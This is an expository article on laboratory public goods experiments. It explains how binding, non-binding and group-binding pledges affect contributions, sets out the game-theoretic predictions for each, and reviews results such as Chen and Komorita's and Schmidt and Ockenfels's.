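# Binding and Non-binding Pledges in Public Goods Experiments

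## What is a pledge experiment?

A pledge experiment is a laboratory study of cooperation in which the members of a group first announce how much they will give to a common fund and then decide how much to give. Economists and social psychologists have used such experiments since the 1970s to learn whether pledging makes people give more, and whether a pledge has to be binding to have that effect. Some versions let members break their pledges without penalty, while others bind each member to their own pledge or commit the whole group to an amount.

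After the announcement, participants play a public goods game, the standard laboratory model of a social dilemma. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, define a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual is tempted, at least some of the time, to make an uncooperative choice, although everyone ends up worse off if all do so. Public radio listeners face one when they decide whether to donate, as do neighbours asked to contribute to town fireworks that will not happen if nobody gives.

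### The game without pledges

Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes one of the simplest public goods experiments. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Without talking, each puts between $0 and $5 into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, including any who contributed nothing.

In general terms, a group has *n* members, and each receives an endowment *E* at the start of a round. A member contributes *c* and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the total by a factor λ and pays every member the same share:

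earnings = *E* − *c* + (λ/*n*) × total contributions, where 1 < λ < *n*

Money grows in the fund because λ is above 1, so the group earns most when everyone gives everything. But each unit returns only λ/*n* to the person who gave it, which is less than one unit because λ is below *n*. This λ/*n* is called the marginal return.

Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, used groups of four, an endowment of 10 experimental dollars (about 13 real cents each) and a factor of 1.6. The marginal return is then 0.4. A member who puts in one dollar gets 40 cents back and so loses 60 cents, while the other three gain 40 cents each. If members give either everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

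| Members who give all 10 | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

Any giver who switches to keeping the money gains 6, whatever the others do (16 becomes 22, 12 becomes 18, and so on down the table). A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing, and four such players earn 10 each instead of the 16 they would earn if all gave. Two other payoffs also matter for pledges, the 22 a player is tempted to earn as the only free rider and the 4 a player earns as the only giver.

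Real players do not behave like that, at least at first. When people play once, Ledyard puts total giving at 40% to 60% of the maximum, with some people giving nothing, some everything, and others an amount in between. In the game above, four players who each give half earn 13 apiece. Giving falls when the game is repeated. In three repeated experiments from the 1980s that Ledyard summarizes, contributions fell from 50% to 9%, from 68% to 8%, and from 51% to 19%.

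This pattern is common but not universal. Ledyard counts twelve design choices even in the envelope game, from group size to whether contributions are private, and at least one experimenter had found a significant effect for each. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features across 360 conditions with 7,100 online participants. Players who could not punish one another contributed 73% of their endowment on average, but that average includes some games where they could chat or reward each other.

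In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026), pairs played 20 to 25 rounds without knowing which would be the last. Partners with equal endowments and equally productive contributions gave about 70% of their endowments, and their contributions stayed roughly steady. Their marginal return was 0.8, so contributing cost a player little, and with only one partner, each player knew whom to reward or blame.

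Researchers still dispute why giving usually declines. One explanation starts from conditional cooperators, people willing to give if others give about as much. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues explain that players who gave more than the average feel exploited and cut back, while players at or below the average keep giving the same amount, so the average falls round after round. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* supports a rival explanation, that players slowly learn which choice pays them best. The dispute matters for pledges because a believable assurance that others will give could prevent the decline if players cut back because they feel exploited. If they are just working out the payoffs, an assurance with nothing behind it should help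 much less.

### Partners, strangers and thresholds

Experimenters who repeat the game must also decide whether to keep the same groups. In a fixed group, a player may give early to encourage the others, and anyone who breaks a pledge must play the next round with the same people. Reshuffling the groups after every round removes both considerations.

In 1988 the economist James Andreoni compared fixed groups with groups reshuffled by computer, using groups of five, 50 tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.5. If early giving were strategic, the fixed groups should have given more. Ledyard reports that they gave less, an average of 16.6 tokens over ten rounds compared with 20.7 in the reshuffled groups. Both started at about half of the endowment, but by the last round the fixed groups gave 5.8 tokens and the reshuffled groups 12.2. Andreoni concluded that strategy did not explain the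 early giving. Ledyard is more cautious, because reshuffled players see a noisier history and may learn more slowly.

A different change alters the incentives themselves. In a threshold public good the fund pays out only if total contributions reach a set level *T*:

earnings = *E* − *c* + *r* if total contributions are at least *T*, and *E* − *c* otherwise

Here *r* is a fixed reward that goes to every member, whether or not they gave. Robyn Dawes and three colleagues ran a version in 1986 with seven people, each holding $5 that they could only give or keep. If enough of them gave, everyone received $10. If three givers are required and a player expects exactly two others to give, keeping the $5 leaves that player with $5, because the group falls short, while giving it brings $10. Giving can therefore be the selfish choice when the player's own gift is needed to reach three. If three others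 are already giving, keeping the money brings $15 instead of $10, so the player again has an incentive to free ride.

About half the players (51%) gave when the group needed three givers, and 64% gave when it needed five. The researchers then altered the payoffs to see why the others did not give. A money-back rule, under which givers recovered their $5 if the group failed, raised giving only slightly, to 61% and 65%. Giving rose much more, to 86% and 93%, when non-givers in a successful group ended up with the same $10 as givers. At least in this game, the chance to do better than the givers seems to have deterred people more than the fear of wasting their money.

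Higher thresholds also raise the risk of failure. In an experiment by Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport, each player in a group of five had 5 tokens. As the threshold rose from 10 to 15 to 20 tokens, average giving rose from 53% to 66% to 73% of the endowment, but the groups' success rate fell from 85% to 80% to 39%.

Pledges can serve a purpose in a game with a threshold that they lack in the ordinary game. Members who all want the group to succeed still have to settle who gives how much, and even a non-binding pledge might help them do so. We can therefore infer little about whether pledges work without a threshold from an experiment in which they work with one.

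### Adding the pledge

In the four-person game, the pledge stage can be simple. Each member types a number between 0 and 10, and the computer shows the numbers to the group before anyone contributes. In *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2023) divide each round into four steps, in which players pledge, see the pledges, make their decisions and get feedback on what everyone did. Instead of contributing, the three players in their game can each take up to 20 tokens from a common fund of 60, so they pledge how much they intend to take.

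The design choice with the largest consequences for the payoffs is whom the pledge binds.

- A **non-binding pledge** leaves the table of earnings as it was. All four members can pledge 10, and one of them can then keep the 10 and earn 22. Standard theory treats such a pledge as cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing and changes no payoff, and expects it to have no effect.
- An **individually binding pledge** obliges its maker to pay what he or she announced. The other members may still pledge nothing, so somebody who pledges 10 alone is stuck with earnings of 4.
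- A **group-binding pledge** turns the members' pledges into an amount that everyone must contribute. This needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the lowest pledge or the average. If the rule produces a common contribution *g*, each member earns 10 + 0.6*g*, which lies somewhere between 10 and 16. Nobody can be left with 4, and nobody can get 22.

*The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma* (Chen and Komorita, 1994) varied how binding the pledges were. According to Kurzban and colleagues, pledges in one condition bound every group member to the same amount, while pledges in another bound only the person who made them. Xiao-ping Chen's doctoral thesis, *The group-based binding pledge as a solution to public goods problems* (1995), studied the group-binding form with 256 students in groups of four.

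Some designs fall between these types. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021), two players each made a pledge, saw both pledges and voted on whether to accept them. The pledges took effect only if both players accepted; otherwise each received a payoff that did not depend on the pledges. A generous player could therefore pledge a large amount and vote against the deal if the partner pledged too little.

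The form of the message varies as well. Bochet and Putterman studied groups that could only exchange numbers and others whose members could follow the number with a ready-made sentence promising a specific amount, which the instructions described as non-binding. They compared these with earlier treatments that used a chat room or face-to-face discussion. People who can talk can explain the dilemma to a member who has not understood it, propose a joint plan, appeal to fairness or judge whether the others sound trustworthy. People who can only exchange numbers can do none of this, so "communication" is a poor name for a single experimental treatment.

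Pledges also differ in whether players can revise them. Bochet and Putterman's players had up to 90 seconds to change their numbers after seeing everyone else's, while in an otherwise similar experiment by Rick Wilson and Jane Sell, each player sent one announcement per round. Revision helps a group converge on a figure, but it also lets a player announce a high number to lure the others into raising theirs. In an experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, players adjusted their contributions on screen during a 90-second countdown, and the figure showing at the end was their actual contribution. In one condition players could raise or lower their figure, so a high figure early in the round meant little, while in the other they could only raise it, so each increase was binding.

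The idea behind the upward-only version comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two people each willing to give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did the same, but neither wanting to go first. He suggested they take turns giving small amounts, so that neither is ever far ahead. The same problem arises in pledge experiments in which one member leads and the rest follow. The leader carries more of the risk, and the followers know something about the leader's intentions before they choose, which they wouldn't if everyone pledged at once.

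Finally, designers choose what players learn afterwards. Berlemann, Dittrich and Markwardt (2004), in *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments*, always showed players the sum of the announcements before they contributed. In one treatment, players later learned only the group's total contribution. In another, they saw what each member had announced and contributed, so they could tell who had broken a promise. Bochet and Putterman showed individual contributions but changed the letters identifying members every period, so no one could follow a particular promise-breaker from one period to the next.

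### What the experimenters measure, and against what

Pledge experiments measure the size of the pledge, the contribution rate (the share of the endowment that people give) and fulfilment (how closely contributions match pledges). A high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. In the four-person game, a member who pledges 8 and gives 5 has made a high pledge and a middling contribution, with a shortfall of 3. A member who pledges 2 and gives 2 has fulfilled the pledge completely but contributed little. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, found that a stage in which players graded one another's behaviour raised pledges without necessarily raising cooperation afterwards, so judging the grading by pledges alone could overstate its benefit.

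Fulfilling a pledge is evidence of honesty only when people are free to break it, since a binding rule guarantees fulfilment. Fulfilment also has to be measured for each person, because group totals can hide differences between what each person pledged and gave. If one member pledges 10 and gives 6 while another pledges 2 and gives 6, pledges and contributions both total 12, but neither member gave what they pledged. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2011), in *Announcement, observation and honesty in the voluntary contributions game*, treated the truthfulness of announcements as a separate result from the level of giving.

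An experiment can measure whether pledging changes contributions only if it includes a control with no pledge stage. Suppose that groups give 50% after non-binding pledges and 70% after binding ones. The 20-point difference is the effect of making the pledge binding. If similar groups with no pledge stage also give 50%, the non-binding pledge had no effect, and if they give 60%, it lowered contributions. Chen and Komorita included this control. Goeschl and Soldà did not, because they wanted to know how a member's trustworthiness changes cooperation when pledging already takes place. Their design therefore cannot measure the effect of adding a pledge stage.

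A reader also can't replace the missing control with one from another laboratory. Baseline giving ranges from under 10% in the last round of some early experiments to about 70% in Wang and colleagues' pairs, so a pledge could look like a success or a failure depending on the baseline chosen.

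## What does theory predict for pledges that bind and pledges that do not?

Game theorists analyze a pledge stage by working backwards. They first work out what each member would contribute given the pledges, then which pledges are worth making. The standard benchmark assumes that all members care only about their own money and know this about one another. Real players often violate this assumption, but the benchmark gives different predictions for different kinds of pledge, and those predictions make departures from it easier to interpret. The calculations below use the four-person game in which each member has 10 dollars and contributions to the fund are multiplied by 1.6, so a dollar contributed returns 40 cents to its giver and costs 60 cents on net.

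### Pledges that bind nobody

Suppose that all four members have announced 10, and call one of them Ana. She now chooses a contribution *c*, while the other three give *C* between them. She earns

10 − 0.6*c* + 0.4*C*

The announcements do not appear in this formula. Each dollar Ana gives costs her 60 cents whatever the others do, so she gives nothing, and the others reason the same way. At the pledge stage she has no reason to announce 10 rather than 0 or 7, because no number will change what anyone does. Bochet and Putterman conclude that selfish players who know one another to be selfish would type random numbers. A lie would gain them nothing, since nobody would believe it. Repeating the game doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody gives in round ten, so nobody in round nine has any future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

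Cheap talk can still work in other games. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two people who want to eat together and have four restaurants to choose from, three of them equally good. One says which good restaurant she is going to, and they meet there. Her message does not itself affect her payoff or bind her, but it passes two tests of whether a listener should believe what a speaker says she will do.

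- A message is **self-committing** if the speaker wants to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes it.
- A message is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Ana's pledge of 10 fails both tests. If the other three believe her and give 10 each, she earns 16 by keeping her word and 22 by breaking it, so the pledge is not self-committing. She also gains 40 cents from every dollar the others put in, whether or not she means to give, so it is not self-signalling. Even a listener who trusts her completely does best by keeping his money. Farrell and Rabin reach the same result for the prisoner's dilemma, the two-person counterpart of this game, and conclude that talking cannot lead the players to cooperate.

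They also point out that every game with cheap talk has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choices. Even the restaurant game has an equilibrium in which messages are ignored. The public goods game with selfish players has no other kind, so pledges don't matter in any of its equilibria.

### Pledges that bind their maker

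If the computer collects whatever each member pledges, Ana's pledge affects her earnings exactly as her contribution did before, so each dollar pledged costs her 60 cents and her best pledge is 0. The rule stops her from breaking a pledge but gives her no reason to make one. The dilemma has moved from the contribution stage to the pledge stage, and Chen and Komorita interpret their results as a "two-stage dilemma".

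Self-interest thus predicts zero contributions whether or not pledges are binding, but it does not predict the same pledges in both cases. A non-binding pledge of 10 is free, while a binding pledge of 10 costs its maker 6 dollars if nobody else pledges. Pledges may well shrink when they become binding, but smaller pledges alone don't show that binding has reduced contributions.

Letting one member go first does not change the prediction that selfish players contribute nothing. In *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation*, Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues (2011) put people in groups of three and gave each person €10 per round, which they could either keep or contribute in full. In one treatment a leader made a binding contribution before the others chose, and in another the leader only announced a plan. Followers who see the leader's €10 in the fund still earn more by keeping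 their own, so a selfish leader who foresees this gives nothing. An announcement doesn't change anyone's payoffs, so the predicted contribution is also zero in that treatment.

### Pledges that bind the whole group

The prediction changes if the pledges fix one contribution *g* for everybody. Each member then earns 10 + 0.6*g*, so all four want *g* to be as high as possible.

When everyone must contribute the average pledge, each member does best to pledge everything, whatever the others pledge. If Ana, one of four members, raises her pledge by one dollar, the average rises by 25 cents. She pays 25 cents more, the four members together contribute a dollar more, and she gets 40 cents back from the fund, a gain of 15 cents. In general, the gain per dollar pledged is (λ − 1)/*n*, which is positive whenever a dollar in the fund returns more than a dollar to the group (λ > 1). For example, suppose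 the others have pledged 10, 4 and 0. If Ana pledges 0, the average is 3.5 and everyone earns 12.10. If she pledges 10, the average is 6 and everyone earns 13.60.

Under a rule that everyone must contribute the lowest pledge, the argument is slightly weaker. Pledging 10 can never hurt Ana, because it commits her to give only as much as the least willing member offers. But it may not help her either. If another member pledges 0, the minimum is 0 whatever she pledges, so four pledges of 0 form an equilibrium. To reach the good outcome, players have to work out that a low pledge has no advantage.

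One confused or stubborn member can also do more damage under the lowest-pledge rule than under the average rule. If three members pledge 10 and the fourth pledges 0, everyone contributes 7.5 and earns 14.50 under the average rule, whereas everyone contributes nothing and earns 10 under the lowest-pledge rule.

These results depend on the members having the same interests. If all four members contributed a dollar, a member who received only 20 cents for each dollar contributed, instead of 40, would get back 80 cents. That member would pledge 0 under either rule, and under the lowest-pledge rule could thereby veto any common contribution.

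Where interests do coincide, high contributions under a group-binding rule say little about goodwill, since purely selfish players would contribute just as much.

### Thresholds give words something to do

Non-binding pledges can do more when the fund needs a minimum amount. In one version of the seven-person experiment by Robyn Dawes and his colleagues, the group needed three givers. Nobody giving is an equilibrium, because a lone gift of $5 achieves nothing. So is every outcome in which exactly three people give, since a giver who backs out makes the group fail and a fourth gift adds nothing. There are 35 ways to choose three givers from seven people, and pledges could help the group settle on one.

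Here a pledge can pass Farrell and Rabin's tests. Suppose Ana says she will give, and the others plan around her so that exactly two more people give. Her $5 then decides whether the group succeeds, so she wants to keep her word. She also would not want to mislead them, because if she means to keep her money, she is better off when they know it and find three other givers.

But "I will not give" is just as believable, and a member who gets the others to accept it earns $15 instead of $10, so everyone would like to be one of the four who keep their money. Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) analysed a similar mixture of common and opposed interests among firms deciding whether to enter a market that only one of them can profitably serve. It showed that cheap talk could partly coordinate the firms, but not completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

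Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, studied cheap talk in groups of three where two contributions were enough to provide the public good. Each player's endowment was private information. Without messages, the data strongly supported the equilibrium model. When players could first send one of two messages, the results were mixed, because players relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic about the ones they sent.

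Palfrey and Rosenthal returned to the problem with Roy in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (2015). Groups again needed two contributors out of three, but now each player's cost of contributing was private. Ideally the two players with the lowest costs would contribute, though everyone has some reason to leave it to the others. The researchers calculated the most efficiency each form of communication could add, then compared a choice of two messages, a larger set of numbers and free text chat. Only chat produced a significant gain, and it reached the theoretical limit. Numbers did little even in a game where they could help in theory, so it is risky to treat a numerical pledge as a substitute for conversation.

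Binding pledges are not always better in theory. *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?* (Chang, 2020) studies groups whose members have private information and contribute over several rounds. If the good is a club good, which people who do not pay cannot use, cheap talk with enough rounds can lead to an efficient outcome. Hesitant members can signal early that they will contribute and drop out if total contributions look too low. Every equilibrium of the game with commitments is inefficient. For a public good, cheap talk loses its value because the game has no equilibrium in which messages carry information.

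### Players who dislike breaking a promise

In the ordinary game, then, communication can raise contributions only if something outside the game changes the payoffs, or if the players are not all selfish or not all known to be. Bochet and Putterman consider players who lose something by breaking their word. Suppose Ana has pledged *p*, and each dollar she falls short feels as bad to her as losing *k* dollars. Giving one more dollar costs her 0.6 and spares her *k*, so she keeps her promise if *k* is above 0.6, gives nothing if it is below, and is indifferent if it is exactly 0.6. For example, if everyone has pledged 10 and the others keep their promises, Ana gets 22 − 10*k* by giving nothing and 16 by giving 10, which are equal at *k* = 0.6.

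This simple version can't explain someone who pledges 8 and gives 5. To explain that, the model needs each extra dollar of shortfall to hurt more than the one before. If a shortfall of *s* dollars hurts Ana as much as losing 0.1*s*² dollars, the next dollar of shortfall hurts by about 0.2*s* dollars. At *s* = 3 this reaches 60 cents, which is what she gains by keeping a dollar, so she gives 5 after pledging 8. Psychologists and economists have given several explanations for why a shortfall would hurt at all.

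An aversion to breaking promises does not by itself make people generous. If Ana knows that she will keep her word, any pledge she makes is in effect individually binding, and her best pledge is 0 if nobody reacts to it. She needs another reason to pledge, such as the hope of persuading others to contribute. Each dollar she pledges and pays costs her a net 60 cents, while each dollar it draws from the others brings her 40 cents. She recovers this loss if each dollar she pledges draws at least $1.50 from the other three together.

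A player with few scruples, say *k* = 0.1, who pledges a dollar and doesn't pay feels discomfort worth only 10 cents, and comes out ahead if the pledge raises the others' total contributions by more than 25 cents. The people least likely to honour large pledges therefore lose the least by making them, so a group that sees four pledges of 10 learns little about who will pay.

### Players who match what others give

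A pledge can raise other people's contributions only if some of them respond to it, as conditional cooperators might. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of an experiment designed to measure how a player's contribution depends on what others contribute. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern in more than 7,000 observations, although free riding was frequent.

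People may match others' contributions because they dislike unequal earnings. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* models a player who loses β for each dollar by which he earns more than the others and α for each dollar by which he earns less, averaged over the other members. Suppose the other three give 10. If Ana holds back a dollar, she gains 60 cents but loses β because she ends up a dollar ahead of each of them. She gives 10 as well if β is at least 0.6, the same threshold as for the broken promise, though here she has promised nothing.

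In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a single known free rider is enough to end all giving in this group. Suppose Ana and two others give equal amounts and the fourth member gives nothing. If Ana holds back a dollar, she gains 60 cents as before, but she moves ahead of only two people and narrows her gap with the free rider. She keeps giving only if β is at least 0.9 + α/2. Nobody can meet this condition under the model's assumptions that β is below 1 and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. With other payoffs, the fair-minded players could prevail. Fehr and Schmidt conclude more broadly that the economic environment determines whether fair-minded or selfish players dominate.

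If all four members have a β of at least 0.6, any equal contribution from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium, so the social dilemma becomes a coordination problem. Farrell and Rabin suggest that the prisoner's dilemma, played for moderate stakes, is really a coordination problem too. A pledge of 10 is then self-committing, since Ana wants to give 10 if the others believe her and give 10 too.

It is still doubtful whether the group should believe a member's pledge. The game theorist Robert Aumann illustrated the problem in 1990 with two hunters. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Announcing "stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants to be believed, because 8 is better than 7. Aumann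 concluded that the announcement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal. Pledges raise the same disagreement, because a free rider wants the group to believe her pledge of 10 as much as an honest member does.

Players in a real group do not know which of the others are selfish. Bochet and Putterman expect that conditional cooperators and truth-tellers would use high pledges to find one another, while selfish players might imitate them for a while and then keep their money. Pledges could then help some groups and hurt others without changing the average contribution.

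Distrust can also lead people to break pledges they made sincerely. If everyone pledges 10 but Ana expects the others to give 7 on average, she will give 7 to match them, 3 less than she pledged.

Binding helps conditional cooperators only if it protects them from giving much more than the others. Kurzban and colleagues argue that a pledge binding only its maker does not protect them when everyone pledges at once, because Ana has to commit before she knows what the others have pledged. Under a group-binding rule, she can pledge 10 whatever she expects the others to do.

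### Schelling's small steps

Thomas Schelling proposed another kind of protection, which is to give in small successive steps. Ana loses 6 dollars if she commits 10 at once and nobody follows. If the members instead commit one dollar at a time, and she waits for the others to match her before adding another, she never risks more than 60 cents. Each step also shows her whether the others are willing to contribute, and a group of conditional cooperators can reach 10 dollars each in ten steps.

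Purely selfish players gain nothing from giving in small steps in the ordinary game. Nobody gives at the last step, so at the step before it nobody has any later giving to protect, and the same reasoning rules out giving at every earlier step. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2005), in *Giving Little by Little*, explain an exception discovered by the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews, in which small steps can work for selfish players if finishing the project brings a bonus.

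Duffy and colleagues used groups of three in which each player had six chips worth 10 cents each. A chip in the group account paid 5 cents to every member, and once the account held 12 chips each member received 70 cents, 10 cents more than the usual rate would give. In a single round, a selfish player would put in at most two chips to finish the project, because three would cost 30 cents and return only 25. Three such players cannot reach 12, so they give nothing. With four rounds, they can each put in one chip per round and stop if anyone falls behind. No player gains by quitting this plan, because following it earns 90 cents, while quitting in the first, second, third or fourth round earns 70, 75, 80 or 85 cents.

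Participants in Duffy and colleagues' experiment gave more over four rounds than in a single round, but neither Marx and Matthews's theory nor Schelling's explains the increase well. The increase did not depend on the bonus, contrary to Marx and Matthews. Initial giving also stayed high when players weren't told the group total between rounds. This is hard to explain with Schelling's account, because players who can't see what the others are doing can't test their good faith. Duffy and colleagues suggest that players may make small mistakes or want to live up to what others expect of them.

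Kurzban and colleagues found somewhat better support for Schelling in their countdown experiment. Over ten rounds, contributions fell in groups whose members could raise or lower their figures and held fairly steady in groups whose members could only raise them. The overall difference between the two versions was not significant, but each had only five groups. In a second experiment, some players saw only the lowest current contribution in their group. They knew that everyone had committed at least that much, and they could not see a more generous member to exploit. According to Duffy and colleagues, they contributed more than players who saw only the highest figure.

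### Predictions that separate the accounts

Accounts based on selfishness, promise-keeping and matching all allow for high contributions under a group-binding rule, so results from such a rule cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more for other kinds of pledge. Another account is that pledging or talking gives people a sense of group identity.

| If people mainly... | Non-binding pledges | Individually binding pledges |
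|---|---|---|
| care about their own money | do not change contributions | are near zero |
| dislike breaking promises | predict their makers' own contributions | add little for people who would keep their word anyway |
| match others | raise contributions if others believe them | are cautious unless members can see one another commit |
| identify with the group | raise contributions if pledging strengthens that feeling | add little unless binding strengthens it further |

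The most useful comparison for non-binding pledges is between a player's own pledge and the others' pledges. If Ana pledged 2 and the others pledged 10, promise-keeping predicts that she gives about 2, while matching predicts that she gives more, provided she believes them. If she pledged 10 and the others pledged 2, promise-keeping predicts that she gives about 10, while matching predicts that she gives less. Groups in which everyone pledges about the same amount are much less useful for telling the two motives apart.

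Group identity is harder to isolate because conversation can produce both loyalty and promises. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, Commitment, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, treat these as rival explanations of why discussion promotes cooperation. People who have talked with their group but promised nothing should still give more if identity is the cause, but not if promises are. Chen attributes the effect of a pledge partly to group identity and partly to "criticality", the feeling that one's own contribution is needed. In a threshold game that feeling can be correct, because one contribution may decide whether the group succeeds. In the four-person game, each dollar contributed raises the group's total earnings by 60 cents whatever the others do. If pledges work by making people feel needed, they should therefore work better when there is a threshold.

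## What happens when everyone pledges at once and the degree of binding is varied?

Measuring the effect of binding requires keeping the game the same and changing only whom the pledge commits. Chen and Komorita did this in two experiments, comparing several kinds of pledge with a control that had no pledge stage. They expected pledging to increase cooperation because it lets members tell one another their intentions. It did, by an amount that depended on how much commitment the pledge required.

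Kurzban and colleagues report that pledges and contributions reached up to 73% of the endowment when a pledge committed every group member to the same amount, and came to 36% when it committed only the person who made it. These figures are second-hand, and Chen and Komorita's abstract contains no percentages. Kurzban and colleagues give no rate for the control groups or for non-binding pledges. "Up to 73%" is presumably the best result under the group-binding rule, so the typical gap may be smaller than 37 percentage points.

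The missing control figure matters most for interpreting the 36%. People who cannot pledge at all often give about half of their endowment in a single decision, so individually binding pledges may have raised giving, left it unchanged or even lowered it. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) quotes a cautious conclusion from the original article that "a pledge with a certain degree of commitment may facilitate cooperative behavior".

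### A dilemma in two stages

Chen and Komorita explained their results by treating the pledge and the contribution as two linked dilemmas. They argued that members can coordinate their expectations of one another only if the pledge carries some commitment.

Members learn little from pledges that bind nobody, because a free rider can announce a high number as easily as anyone else. Pledges that bind only their makers are reliable, but when everyone pledges at once, nobody learns of the others' pledges in time to act on them.

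Kurzban and colleagues conclude that commitment helps groups provide public goods only when it does not expose people to being "free ridden," or contributing more than the other members do.

Their explanation fits the two figures, but so does plain selfishness. A selfish player would pledge nothing when pledges bind only the people who make them, and the whole endowment when they bind everyone. In the four-person game, a group-binding rule prevents anyone from earning 4 dollars as the lone giver or 22 dollars as the lone free rider, so the extra giving could come from people who had feared the first outcome or from people who had been tempted by the second. Temptation seemed to matter more than fear in the threshold game that Robyn Dawes and his colleagues ran. If Chen and Komorita's players were similar, fear that others would free ride was not their main reason for holding back.

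However, assuming that players are selfish does not correctly predict the levels. Some players pledged money they expected to lose, and others passed up a higher common contribution that would have made them richer.

### Group feeling or changed incentives

In her doctoral thesis, Chen attributed the effect of pledges to group identity and to people's feeling that their own contribution is critical. She suggested that a pledge system could therefore help with real dilemmas when people cannot meet to talk.

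Under a group-binding rule, participants who feel that their decision is critical may be right. In the ordinary four-person game, a contributed dollar adds only 60 cents to the group's earnings. Suppose instead that everyone must contribute the lowest pledge, and that Ana's is at least a dollar below the others. If she raises it by a dollar, all four members contribute a dollar more, so the group gains $2.40 and Ana gains 60 cents. The payoffs alone could lead a student in her position to pledge more and to report that her decision matters a great deal, even if pledging has no psychological effect.

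Group identity raises a similar problem. The rule gives all four members the same outcome, and people who do well together may like their group more. If a pledge raises both giving and group identity, the giving may have caused the stronger identity. Psychologists have debated the same question for longer in research on face-to-face discussion, where Kopelman and colleagues judge that group identity is not a sufficient explanation.

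Games in which the experimenter requires a minimum contribution and nobody pledges also help show how much pledging itself contributes. Martinsson and Persson (2019), in *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels*, describe the effects of binding minimums as mixed. Minimums raised contributions in two experiments with diminishing returns. They did the same in a third, but the gain wore off as the minimum rose. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, are more positive. In the experiments they review, minimums mostly promoted cooperation, whether the players chose them or an authority imposed them. A minimum can also discourage people who would have given freely, but most of the tests Schmidt and Ockenfels cite found little or no such effect.

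A rule that everybody must give a certain amount can therefore raise giving without a pledge, so at least part of Chen and Komorita's 73% probably came from the rule rather than from pledging. To estimate how much, researchers would have to test the same group rule with and without enforcement.

### One rule with and without enforcement

Schmidt and Ockenfels ran that comparison in Munich in 2018, with 500 participants across all their treatments. People played five rounds in groups of four, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each round. In the main treatments, group members differed in their endowments, in how much they gained from the common fund, and in the fund total beyond which they gained nothing more. Climate policy motivated the study, but the instructions did not mention it.

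Before contributing, each member decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to post and revise proposals, and the screen showed what each proposal would mean for everyone's earnings. Those who stayed out could contribute whatever they liked. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three subjects of negotiation:

- Each negotiator settles only his or her own amount. With enforcement this is an individually binding pledge, and without enforcement it is a non-binding one.
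- The negotiators try to agree on a list with a separate amount for each of them. The list takes effect only if they all accept it, so anyone can veto it.
- Each negotiator proposes one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applies to all who joined. With enforcement this is a group-binding pledge under the lowest-pledge rule, except that people can stay out.

The freedom to stay out creates a new temptation to let others contribute. If three members of the four-person game bind themselves to give 10 each, they earn 12 each and the outsider earns 22, compared with 16 if the outsider joined. But if one of the three also left, the agreement would collapse, because the remaining two would earn only 8 each by giving 10, which is worse than giving nothing. Selfish players would therefore form an agreement of three.

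Schmidt and Ockenfels's theory for their own game likewise predicts that the common minimum works if at least three members join. The theory also allows for outsiders who free ride on the agreement, but 82% of participants joined when it was enforceable, almost the same share as under individual pledges (83%).

The table gives average pledges and contributions as a percentage of the level that would maximise the group's earnings. The averages include people who stayed out of the negotiation.

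| What people negotiated | Pledged, enforced | Given, enforced | Pledged, not enforced | Given, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own amount | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| A separate amount for each member | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| One minimum for all | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

Enforcement lowered individual pledges from 65% to 40% but raised contributions from 34% to 45%, so pledges alone are a misleading measure of its effect. Without enforcement, people promised more but gave about half of what they had promised.

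With enforcement, the common minimum brought in 38 percentage points more than individual pledges (83% against 45%). Without enforcement, a selfish player had no reason to give anything under either rule, but the common minimum still brought in 18 points more (52% against 34%), roughly half of the advantage with enforcement. The other 20 points depended on enforcement, though selfish calculation may not explain all of them, because enforcement also assures conditional cooperators that nobody who joined can undercut them.

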